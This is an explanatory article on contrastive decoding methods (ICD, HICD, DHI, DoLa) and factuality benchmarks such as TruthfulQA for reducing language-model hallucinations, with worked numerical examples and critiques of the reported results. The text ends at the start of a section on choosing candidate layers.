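# Contrastive decoding and activation steering as ways to make language models more factual

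## How a language model chooses a token, and how factual answers are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), appends one token, and repeats the process with the longer passage. Developers train the model by adjusting its billions of numerical parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This process stores many facts in the parameters, but the model still produces false statements, often as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations. The term also covers output that contradicts a document the user supplied, such as an inaccurate summary of an article, but the relevant errors here are false statements about the world.

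Some factual errors occur even though the model has stored the right fact. Two families of methods try to get the model to use these facts without retraining it. Contrastive decoding chooses each token by subtracting the predictions of something less factual, such as a smaller model or an earlier stage of the same model, from the model's own predictions. Activation steering changes the model's internal state as it runs, usually by adding a vector that points from false statements towards true ones.

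### From token to prediction

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Washington State is". The correct continuation is Olympia, and a plausible but wrong one is Seattle. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair to introduce its version of contrastive decoding, but the example can also illustrate how a model ordinarily chooses a token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer in turn then adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta used in much of this research, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

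A layer makes its additions in two steps. Writing h for the running vector, u for its value halfway through the layer and ℓ for the layer's number, and leaving out some rescaling, Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, gives them as:

u_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = u_ℓ + FeedForward_ℓ(u_ℓ)

The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from other tokens and adds its result to the stream. This allows information about "Washington" to reach the position of "is". The feed-forward step is a small neural network that processes each position separately. The numbers these parts produce as the model runs are called its activations.

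After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix called the output head, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if the vocabulary had three tokens, with logits of 2 for Seattle, 1 for Olympia and 0 for Spokane, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here Seattle. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would choose Olympia about one time in four.

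Most of the methods work with log-probabilities, the logarithms of probabilities. A token's log-probability is zero if the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. In the toy example, it is about −0.41 for Seattle and −1.41 for Olympia. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. They also turn ratios into differences, so subtracting one predictor's log-probability for a token from another's measures how many times more likely one predictor makes that token than the other does. Contrastive decoding relies on this subtraction.

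Summing puts long answers at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the total. In one question Sun examines, a false answer of four tokens scored higher than three true answers of 9, 11 and 13 tokens.

### Reading a prediction early

A researcher can apply the output head before the last layer, a technique called early exit or the logit lens. Multiplying the running vector after layer j by the same output matrix and applying softmax gives the next-token probabilities the model would produce if the stack ended there.

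Training fits the output head only to the last layer's vector, but residual connections mean that it can also give sensible readings from earlier layers. Each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the vectors at all depths share one space and, according to Chuang and colleagues, evolve gradually, without abrupt changes. They cite earlier work in which early exit was effective without special training. Not every depth gives an equally useful reading, though. When Sun applied the output head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after each of its 32 layers, the readings from the lower half were close to uniform and carried almost no information about the answer. Taking these readings adds little computation, since a single pass through the model already produces every intermediate vector.

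Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea behind their method with an example in which Seattle has a similar probability at every layer, while Olympia's probability rises in the upper layers. One example cannot establish that stored facts generally emerge this way.

Comparing readings from two depths takes a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. DoLa uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q, let M be their average, token by token. Then:

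JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 when P and Q agree completely and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. If an early layer gives Seattle 0.9 and Olympia 0.1, and the last layer gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.15. A large value means that the layers in between changed the prediction a good deal. It does not tell anyone whether they changed it for the better.

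### Missing facts and unstated facts

A model may fail to name Olympia because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but still output Seattle. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) sorts the possibilities by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether its output honestly reflects that. The model may have the knowledge and express it, have it but fail to express it, lack it and indicate that, or lack it and make something up.

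Language models can lack knowledge for several reasons. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) lists limited coverage of specialist fields such as medicine and law, and facts that changed after training ended. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) adds failure to learn a general rule. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, about a tenth of the right answer.

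The evidence for stored but unstated knowledge is less direct. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, note that a model can give a wrong answer in one context and the right answer in another. They also report that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, distinguishes true answers from false ones much more accurately than the model answers questions. Lin and colleagues describe how such errors could arise. Training rewards a model for matching human text, which contains many misconceptions, so a popular myth can be the likelier continuation even when the truth is also in the training data. They call the resulting false answer an imitative falsehood.

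Contrastive decoding and activation steering can help only when a model's parameters already hold the relevant knowledge but the model fails to state it. Steering methods such as that of Li and colleagues need labelled examples of true and false answers to find a direction in the activations, but the labels do not teach the model new facts. If the name of a town's mayor was missing from the training data, neither method will make the model produce it. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

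The two kinds of error are less distinct than this suggests. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate hallucinations with no basis in the parameters from those caused by a spurious association learned in training, as seems to happen when a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington. They argue that a model produces this second kind of hallucination through much the same internal process it uses to recall a fact, and conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the output is true. If they are right, a signal that appears to track truth may partly reflect recall instead, and it would be least reliable on confident misconceptions, which are among the main targets of both families of methods.

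### TruthfulQA

Much of the evidence on contrastive decoding and activation steering comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories that Lin and colleagues built around imitative falsehoods. The first 437 questions are those left after they discarded any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and they added the other 380 without that check. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, which is scored as false because answers must be literally true of the real world.

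When a model writes its own answer, graders score it from 0 to 1 for truth and again for informativeness. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "I have no comment" asserts nothing, so it earns 1.0 for truth, but on an answerable question it earns only 0.1 for informativeness. A model that replied this way to everything would be perfectly truthful and of no use to anybody. The usual headline score, True\*Info, therefore multiplies the two scores for each answer and averages the products. (Some papers count the answers that are both true and informative, which comes to nearly the same thing.)

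The correction matters because a method that raises the truth score alone may have done little more than make the model evasive. With its default prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 20% of the questions. When Lin and colleagues used a prompt that called for "I have no comment" unless the answer was completely certain, the share of true answers rose to 58%, but the share that was both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

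Human grading is expensive, so most papers rely on GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned to classify answers as true or false, and a similar model for informativeness. GPT-judge agreed with human graders on 90 to 96% of answers from the models they tested, but it has trouble with long or heavily qualified answers. Li and colleagues checked the automated scores by hand on LLaMA-7B and found that they slightly overstated truthfulness and understated informativeness. Lin and colleagues estimate that informed readers would dispute 2 to 6% of the verdicts, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence of improvement.

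The benchmark also has a multiple-choice form, in which the model writes nothing. The researcher computes the log-probability of each reference answer separately and compares them. Take the question of where Walt Disney's body is, with two true and two false reference answers and some invented probabilities, scaled to add up to 1:

| Reference answer | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cremated after his death | true (best answer) | 0.45 |
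| Interred in Glendale, California | true | 0.15 |
| Frozen | false | 0.30 |
| Buried under Disneyland | false | 0.10 |

MC1 is 1 if the best true answer ranks above every false one, as it does here, and 0 otherwise. MC2 is the share of probability that falls on true answers, here 0.60. MC3, as Sun defines it, is the fraction of true answers that rank above every false answer. Here it is 0.5, because only one of the two true answers does. A single close comparison can decide MC1, whereas MC2 depends on every probability in the list.

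Not all papers define these scores the same way, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes an MC3 that counts a question as correct only if all the true answers outrank all the false ones, which would turn the 0.5 above into 0. Its MC2 is 1 if the true answers have more probability than the false ones and 0 otherwise, which would turn 0.60 into 1.

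A more serious worry is that the true answers may be recognisable by their wording. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice form without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar form and length. They found that models score about the same on both versions and judged the older results probably valid. They were most concerned that a model could pick the odd one out among several paraphrases, but this requires seeing all the options at once, and the original scoring never shows them together.

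Some cues, however, appear within a single answer. *judging by the cover*, a web page from 2026, fits a classifier to six features of style and gets 68.9% on the two-choice version, where chance is 50%, again with the questions hidden. The classifier relies mostly on negation. This matters particularly for steering, because a direction learned from TruthfulQA answers could partly encode how true answers are phrased.

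### The other benchmarks

Style affects FACTOR scores much less. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) took real passages and had a language model rewrite one sentence of each into three false versions with as few edits as possible. In one passage, a man named Donne becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. False versions change the year to 1987 or have him decline the post. The model being tested passes an item if it gives the true sentence the highest mean log-probability per token. Taking the mean removes most of the penalty for longer sentences. FACTOR has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news and 236 from expert question-answering. Muhlgay and colleagues also had annotators check 1,200 passages that models had written freely, and report that FACTOR accuracy predicted how factual those passages were.

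*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) grades long answers directly. It prompts a model for a person's biography, breaks the text into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each), and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts, averaged over the biographies the model agreed to write. In one biography, the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023. Wikipedia gives November 2020, so that fact counts as unsupported. ChatGPT scored 58%, and facts early in its biographies were more reliable than later ones. The score measures precision but not recall, so a model can improve its result by writing less.

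*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions collected from trivia websites. One asks for the 1961 commando film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). Each question comes with documents, because the dataset was built to test reading comprehension. Researchers studying stored knowledge usually leave the documents out, so that the questions test plain recall.

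*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can recognise a false answer, not whether it avoids giving one. It has 35,000 samples, most of them built by having ChatGPT write a plausible falsehood to pair with a correct response. One question asks for the party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, and the correct answer is Conservative while the false one is Labour. When ChatGPT was shown one answer at a time and asked whether it contained a hallucination, it was right on 62.6% of the question-answering samples, where guessing would give about 50%. Turner advises against using this benchmark too, and according to *judging by the cover*, the wording of its question-answering part makes the correct answer even easier to guess than in TruthfulQA.

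## Subtracting a weaker model: contrastive decoding and induced hallucinations

The original form of contrastive decoding compares the predictions of two separate language models. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and called the stronger model the expert and the weaker one the amateur. One of the paper's pairs, from Meta's OPT family, has an expert with 13 billion parameters and an amateur with 125 million. Both are ordinary released models that need no further training.

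Contrastive decoding was originally meant to improve fluency, not accuracy. A model that always picks the most likely token soon repeats itself, while one that samples tends to drift off topic. Smaller models do both more often, so Li and colleagues used a small model's preferences to identify what a large one should avoid. On average, human raters preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the more likely tokens. However, *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) found that raters preferred a rival method, contrastive search, about two times in three. Li and colleagues mentioned facts mainly in passing. A large model gives more probability to facts that the small one has not learned, so subtracting the small model's preferences should make those facts more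 likely to appear in the output.

### The score and the plausibility threshold

At each step, the method gives every candidate token x a score:

score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x), if p_expert(x) ≥ α × p_max

score(x) = −∞, otherwise

Here p_max is the probability of the expert's most likely token, and α is the plausibility threshold, between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token is considered only if its probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. They then search for the continuation with the highest total score, though the simplest version picks the highest-scoring token at each step.

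Suppose the text is again "The capital of Washington State is", and the two models give three of the possible next tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Score without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Olympia | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Thursday | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 |

Greedy decoding on the expert alone would choose Seattle. The subtraction scores Olympia above Seattle, because the expert makes Olympia three times as likely as the amateur does, while the two models give Seattle nearly the same probability. Thursday scores far higher than either, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the expert's probability for Thursday, though only 0.001, is a hundred times the amateur's. The threshold removes Thursday, because its probability under the expert is below the cut-off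 of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. Seattle and Olympia both pass, so the method chooses Olympia, which has the higher score of the two.

This happens with real models too. In one example from Li and colleagues, the expert gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, yet its contrastive score was 10.6, well above those of the sensible continuations. When they removed the threshold, the generated text's score for resemblance to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1.

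The threshold also keeps the subtraction from changing easy predictions. After the word piece "unic", both models give a probability of about 0.99 to the piece that completes "unicorn". Its score is therefore close to zero, and many bad continuations would score higher. The threshold excludes them because none has even a tenth of its probability. The subtraction can therefore change the output only where the expert gives more than one candidate enough probability to pass the threshold. This limits how much it can improve factual accuracy. If the expert gave Seattle 0.95 and Olympia 0.03, Olympia would be excluded whatever probability the amateur gave it.

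When a program samples tokens, the threshold changes the text even without the subtraction, because removing unlikely tokens brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, argue that this effect accounts for most of the reported gains in image captioning. They studied models that describe pictures, where the amateur is typically the same model given a blurred image or a misleading instruction. The subtraction raised the scores of objects missing from the picture about as often as it lowered them. When they replaced the subtraction with random noise of similar size and kept the threshold, the benchmark scores stayed the same or improved.

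They did not test text-only models, and the explanation cannot account for every result for those models. Under greedy decoding, the threshold alone changes nothing because the top token always passes it, so any difference from ordinary greedy output must come from the subtraction.

### Contrast strength, reasoning and recall

The original score ignores how likely the expert finds a token once that token has passed the threshold. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a version that keeps the expert's own preference and adds a contrast strength, β:

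score(x) = (1 + β) log p_expert(x) − β log p_amateur(x)

This amounts to multiplying the expert's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the weaker model's, raised to the power β. At β = 0 only the expert counts, and as β grows the ranking approaches that of the original method. The choice of β can change the answer. In the example above, β = 1 gives Olympia 0.90 and Seattle 0.56 (before rescaling), but at β = 0.5 Seattle stays ahead, by 0.53 to 0.52.

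O'Brien and Lewis tested this version on models from the first LLaMA family, with a 65-billion-parameter expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the expert scored 51.0% with greedy decoding. Contrastive decoding raised the score to 57.7% at β = 0.25 and 56.8% at β = 0.5, but lowered it to 44.6% at β = 1. When they sampled many solutions and took the majority answer, the threshold alone brought no benefit, while the full method raised the score with 20 samples from 68% to 74%.

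Recall of facts got slightly worse. The same pair of models' score fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. O'Brien and Lewis noticed that TriviaQA's scoring counted many correct answers as wrong, but their corrected estimates, 85.8% and 83.7%, leave about the same gap. They reused the settings from the reasoning tests without adjusting them for recall, so the loss may be avoidable. Still, it shows that a method can improve a model's answers in general without making them more factual.

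A stronger contrast can also make a model's answers more evasive. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) raised the contrast weight from 0.1 to 2.0 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of truthful answers to TruthfulQA rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%.

### What makes a good amateur

The subtraction rewards any token to which the expert assigns a higher probability than the amateur does, whether or not the token is factually correct. The ideal amateur for improving factual accuracy would therefore match the expert in grammar, reasoning and ability to follow instructions, and differ only in making more factual errors. The shared skills would then cancel out, leaving only the errors to subtract.

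A smaller model fits this description badly. It has stored fewer facts, but it is also worse at following instructions and at producing the kind of answer a question calls for. Subtracting its scores favors tokens that reflect any of the expert's advantages, so a token's score can rise simply because it suits the requested format, whether or not it is true.

Contrastive decoding can also fail when the small model gets the fact right. Suppose the expert gives Olympia a probability of 0.60 and Seattle 0.30, while the amateur gives them 0.50 and 0.10. Both models rank the right answer first, but the ratio of expert to amateur probability is 1.2 for Olympia and 3 for Seattle, so the original method chooses Seattle. The plausibility threshold does not help because both tokens pass it. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this "obvious blindness" in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*.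 In their example, both models rank "bees" as the most obvious answer to a simple question, but contrastive decoding prefers "invertebrates", a much rarer word to which the small model gives a very low score.

They explain the failure by treating contrastive decoding as extrapolation. Models in one family have much the same training and differ mainly in size. If a token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases, then combining the logits of a small and a large model extends the line to a still larger one. Suppose the method subtracts 1/T of the amateur's logit, with T greater than 1. The result ranks tokens as a hypothetical model of this size would:

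size = (expert size^T / amateur size)^(1/(T − 1))

With T = 2 (β = 1 above), combining an expert of 6.9 billion parameters with an amateur of 70 million extrapolates to a model of about 680 billion. But real probabilities do not follow a straight line indefinitely. The probability of an easy answer levels off once even small models have learned it, while that of a rare word may still be rising from near zero, so the extrapolation overestimates the rare word's probability.

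The amateur should come from the expert's own family for the same reason. If the two models were trained on different texts, the subtraction also reverses the amateur's biases. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the amateur is much more likely to mention Biden than the expert is, so subtracting it pushes the output towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024.

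To fix this, they retrain the amateur. They use models of intermediate size to estimate where each token's probability would level off, then adjust the amateur so that the subtraction gives roughly that value. In one comparison on open-ended text, this reduced the share of named entities missing from the relevant Wikipedia pages from 38.2% with ordinary contrastive decoding to 34.1% for OPT-6.7B, but only from 42.2% to 41.1% for Pythia 6.9B.

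Subtracting a smaller model can hurt performance on TruthfulQA. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, tested this with the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Subtracting the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's MC1 score from 37.7 to 33.7 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 37.8 to 28.2, though MC3 rose slightly in both cases. These tests weighted the two models equally. O'Brien and Lewis had found that giving the amateur less weight works better, so the MC1 scores might have fallen less with a lower weight.

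The amount of training an amateur has had may be a better guide to choosing one than its size. When O'Brien and Lewis used a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur on the mathematics problems, their 65-billion-parameter expert scored 49.9%, below the 51.0% it reached without an amateur. With a copy of the same amateur saved a tenth of the way through training, the expert scored 57.0%. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also found that an early checkpoint worked best among several amateurs, but it used models of about 100 million parameters and did not test factual correctness.

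An amateur can also be too weak. When Li and colleagues tried one that predicts each word from only the two before it, text quality dropped because the amateur's crude mistakes had little in common with the expert's. *PruneCD* (2025), which builds its amateur by removing layers, describes the desired amateur as "degraded yet still informative".

### Training an amateur to hallucinate

Zhang and colleagues build an amateur that has the fault they want to remove. Their method, Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), trains a model to state falsehoods fluently and then subtracts its predictions. ChatGPT creates the training samples by rewriting true statements as false ones, worded as naturally as possible. For example, it might change the location of a conference from Bangkok to Singapore.

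For TruthfulQA, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 question-answer pairs from HaluEval, all with hallucinated answers. They used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. A check for overlap found no run of ten words shared between these pairs and TruthfulQA. At each step of decoding, ICD then computes:

score(x) = β log p_original(x) − log p_hallucinating(x)

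Here β multiplies the original model's term, so raising it makes the subtraction relatively weaker, whereas raising β in O'Brien and Lewis's formula makes it stronger. The full method also includes the plausibility threshold, but on TruthfulQA Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 and the threshold to 0, which lets every token through. An answer's score is then the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models, and the threshold cannot be responsible for any gain.

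Training the model on true statements instead can make it less factual. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 3,500 accurate biographies, its factual precision fell by more than half. It also began to answer nearly every request, including those about people it had previously declined to describe, which suggests that fine-tuning had trained it to answer even when it lacked the information.

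They then compared several amateurs, always with Llama2-7B-Chat as the expert:

| Amateur | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy baseline) | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| The same chat model, prompted to fabricate | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| Llama2-7B base model, before chat training | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on false answers | 43.0 | 65.6 | 38.2 |
| 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on false answers | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

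The prompted amateur has the same weights as the expert, and so in principle the same skills, but subtracting it hardly changes MC1. Its prompt asks for "false or fabricated information", and a model can comply by inventing any falsehood, which does not necessarily raise the probability of the errors the expert tends to make. In mathematics, O'Brien and Lewis similarly gained only one point by giving the expert examples of wrong solutions and subtracting the result.

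Fine-tuning the amateur works much better, and the difference is clearest with larger experts. With the 70-billion-parameter chat model as the expert, subtracting the ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model lowered MC1 to 33.7, while subtracting a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model raised it to 51.0. The expert and the size of the amateur are the same in both tests, so the difference must come from what the amateur has learned.

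ICD's gains may not reflect factual accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues made the amateur by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2, but used the chat version as the expert. The amateur therefore lacks the expert's training in following instructions as well as its accuracy, and the table suggests that this matters. Subtracting the original base model, which had not been trained to hallucinate, already gives 4.2 of the 8.7 points that ICD gains on MC1. Chat training teaches some honesty, but it also teaches a style of answering, and the subtraction favors answers that reflect both.

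The false answers also have a distinctive style, because ChatGPT wrote them all. An amateur trained on them could learn to favour that style, and the subtraction would then penalise false answers partly for their style. A natural control would be an amateur fine-tuned on true answers to the same questions, but the comparison does not include one.

The format of the training data seems to matter little. False summaries gave an MC1 of 45.2 and false dialogue 46.2, almost as high as false answers to questions, though the gap in MC2 was wider. Quantity mattered more, since 1,000 synthetic samples gave an MC1 of only 39.1. That is about the same as with 294 real hallucinations that human experts had picked out from the chat model's own answers, which suggests that each real error is more useful than a synthetic one, but real errors take much more work to collect. ICD hardly changed general ability.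 On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the chat model scored 46.4 without ICD and 46.0 with it.

### Dispersed attention and a changed training loss

ICD needs a second set of trained weights. *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the amateur by disrupting the expert itself. Using questions paired with right and wrong answers, it measures how sensitive the model's loss on each kind of answer is to the output of each attention head. It combines the two measurements into one score, then makes the highest-scoring heads give equal weight to every token so far. A head that had focused on "Washington" when predicting the name of the capital would now attend just as much to "The" and "of". The rest of the model works as before, and the disrupted model's output tends to be wrong but plausible. HICD then subtracts this output using the same formula as O'Brien and Lewis.

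This helps most when the answer depends on the text in front of the model. With LLaMA-7B, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, rose from 77.6% to 84.2%. The results on facts are mixed:

| Model and method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 23.6 | 41.2 | 19.3 |
| LLaMA-7B with HICD | 25.5 | 53.7 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 28.5 | 43.3 | 22.4 |
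| LLaMA2-7B with HICD | 24.0 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

For LLaMA2-7B, MC2 and MC3 rose but MC1 fell. On FACTOR, LLaMA-7B improved by about 2 points on Wikipedia passages and 3.6 on news. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their induced errors are less useful for factual tasks than for tasks with a supporting text. In their comparison on LLaMA-7B, even a prompt telling the model to fabricate gave a higher MC1 (28.0), though a much lower MC2. That fits the idea that an amateur should share the expert's fault. Scattering a model's attention makes it use the context less well, which is a different fault from repeating a popular myth.

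Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, return to fine-tuning but change what the amateur learns. Their objection to ICD is that training on specific false answers teaches a narrow range of errors. If every sample about a capital replaces it with the country's largest city, the amateur may learn that mistake and few others. DHI (Diverse Hallucination Induction) starts from correct sentences and marks the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Olympia" in "The capital of Washington State is Olympia". Ordinary training would add up −log p over all the tokens and make that sum as small as possible. Simplified, the DHI loss is:

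loss = −Σ log p(other tokens) − w Σ log p(answer tokens)

The best results came with w = 0.05, which gives the answer tokens a twentieth of their normal weight in the loss. The amateur learns to write the sentence but is only weakly trained to complete it correctly, and it is not trained toward any particular wrong answer. Guo and colleagues describe the answer tokens as having a negative loss, which would push the model away from the truth, but their formula only reduces the weight of those tokens. They also block later tokens from attending to the answer during training, so that the disruption does not spread to the rest of the sentence.

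With 9,196 training sentences and the same Llama 2 chat model as expert, DHI scored 41.9 on MC1, 72.6 on MC2 and 45.0 on MC3. Guo and colleagues report an improvement on all three over ICD, for which they list scores of 40.5, 69.7 and 41.3. But Zhang and colleagues had reported an MC1 of 46.3 for ICD, which is 4.4 points above DHI. On MC2 and MC3, DHI leads by about three to four points whichever set of ICD figures is used. The new loss accounts for only part of that lead. Without it, but with the other changes, DHI scored 40.5, 70.7 and 43.0.

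## Subtracting an earlier layer: how DoLa works

The methods described so far get their weaker prediction from a second model or from a second run of the expert with parts of it disrupted. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) takes it from an earlier layer of the expert, so one pass through the model produces both predictions, with no need to train an amateur or find a smaller model from the same family.

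Chuang and colleagues based DoLa on existing evidence that a transformer's earlier layers mostly carry information about grammar, such as parts of speech, while much of its factual knowledge appears in later layers. If so, an earlier layer's prediction should be plausible but less factual, and subtracting it from the final layer's prediction should leave what the later layers added.

### One step of decoding

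The user first chooses a range of candidate layers. For each new token, DoLa then goes through five steps:

1. Run the model as usual, keeping the running vector after each candidate layer.
2. Apply the output head to each of those vectors, which gives one next-token prediction per candidate layer.
3. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each of these predictions and the final layer's. The candidate with the largest divergence becomes the premature layer.
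4. Subtract the premature layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's, for tokens that pass the plausibility threshold.
5. Apply softmax to the resulting scores, then take the top token or sample one.

Step 4 uses the same score and 0.1 threshold as original contrastive decoding, with the final layer as the expert and the premature layer as the amateur.

Take "The capital of Washington State is" again, with two candidate layers and invented probabilities. For simplicity, "other" stands for a single third token.

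| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Olympia | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Other | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The divergence from the final layer is about 0.096 for layer 16 and 0.012 for layer 24, so DoLa selects layer 16. All three tokens pass the threshold, which is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Their scores are:

- Seattle: log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0
- Olympia: log(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39
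- Other: log(0.1 / 0.4) = −1.39

Olympia has the highest score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.76 for Olympia, 0.19 for Seattle and 0.05 for the other token. Greedy decoding on the final layer alone would have chosen Seattle.

As with a smaller amateur, the subtraction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the two cities' numbers were swapped, Olympia would lead in the final layer, but DoLa would choose Seattle because it gained more between the two layers. In practice, DoLa both corrects errors and introduces them. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B gave July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and the correct date, August 2, with DoLa. Asked about the effects of red shoes, it answered "I have no comment" with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the grader marked false.

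Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, publishes an implementation that differs from this description in ways that could affect which layer it selects. LLaMA models rescale the final vector to a standard size before applying the output head, but the code applies the head to the earlier vectors without rescaling them. Vectors from early layers in these models are usually small, so their logits are small too, and softmax turns those logits into nearly equal probabilities.

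The code also measures divergence differently. The Jensen-Shannon formula measures how far each of the two distributions lies from their average. The code instead measures how far the average lies from each distribution, which has no upper limit. This value grows very large when an early layer spreads probability over tokens that have almost none in the final layer. As a result, the code tends to select an early layer with a flat distribution whenever the final layer puts most of its probability on a few tokens. When the code processes several texts at once, it also averages their divergences and uses one premature layer for all of them.

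### Which predictions change late

Chuang and colleagues chose the layer separately for each token because of a pattern they saw in LLaMA-7B. They asked the model who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. As it wrote its answer (Wole Soyinka, in 1986), they compared the prediction at every second layer with the final one. For the name and the date, the divergence was still very high in the upper layers. For function words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question such as "Nobel Prize", it was close to zero from the middle layers on, meaning that the remaining layers hardly changed the prediction.

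The DoLa paper checks this on more text by running LLaMA-7B over about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a set of news sentences with the names of people, places and organizations marked. At each position, it records which layer's prediction differed most from the final layer's. For tokens outside names, this was layer 0, the word embeddings, 76% of the time. For tokens in names, it was layer 0 only 36% of the time and one of layers 20 to 30 about 59% of the time. The figures are somewhat noisy because the model was reading fixed sentences, and the word it predicted may have been of a different kind from the one in the text.

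This is good evidence that LLaMA-7B settles on names in later layers than other words, but weaker evidence that the late layers add facts. Names are harder to predict than function words in any text, including fiction, and the test did not measure whether the late changes made the predictions more accurate.

The pattern is also less clear in a newer model. *PruneCD* gives divergences for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three questions, including one about whom Helen Keller dedicated her autobiography to. At layer 30, two layers from the end, the prediction for "Alexander" still differed a little from the final one, while "Graham" and "Bell" had settled completely, which makes sense because the first name makes the rest predictable. But the letter and colon that introduce the answer, which are pure formatting, had settled even less than "Alexander", as had the first word of an answer about matadors.

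### Choosing the candidate layers

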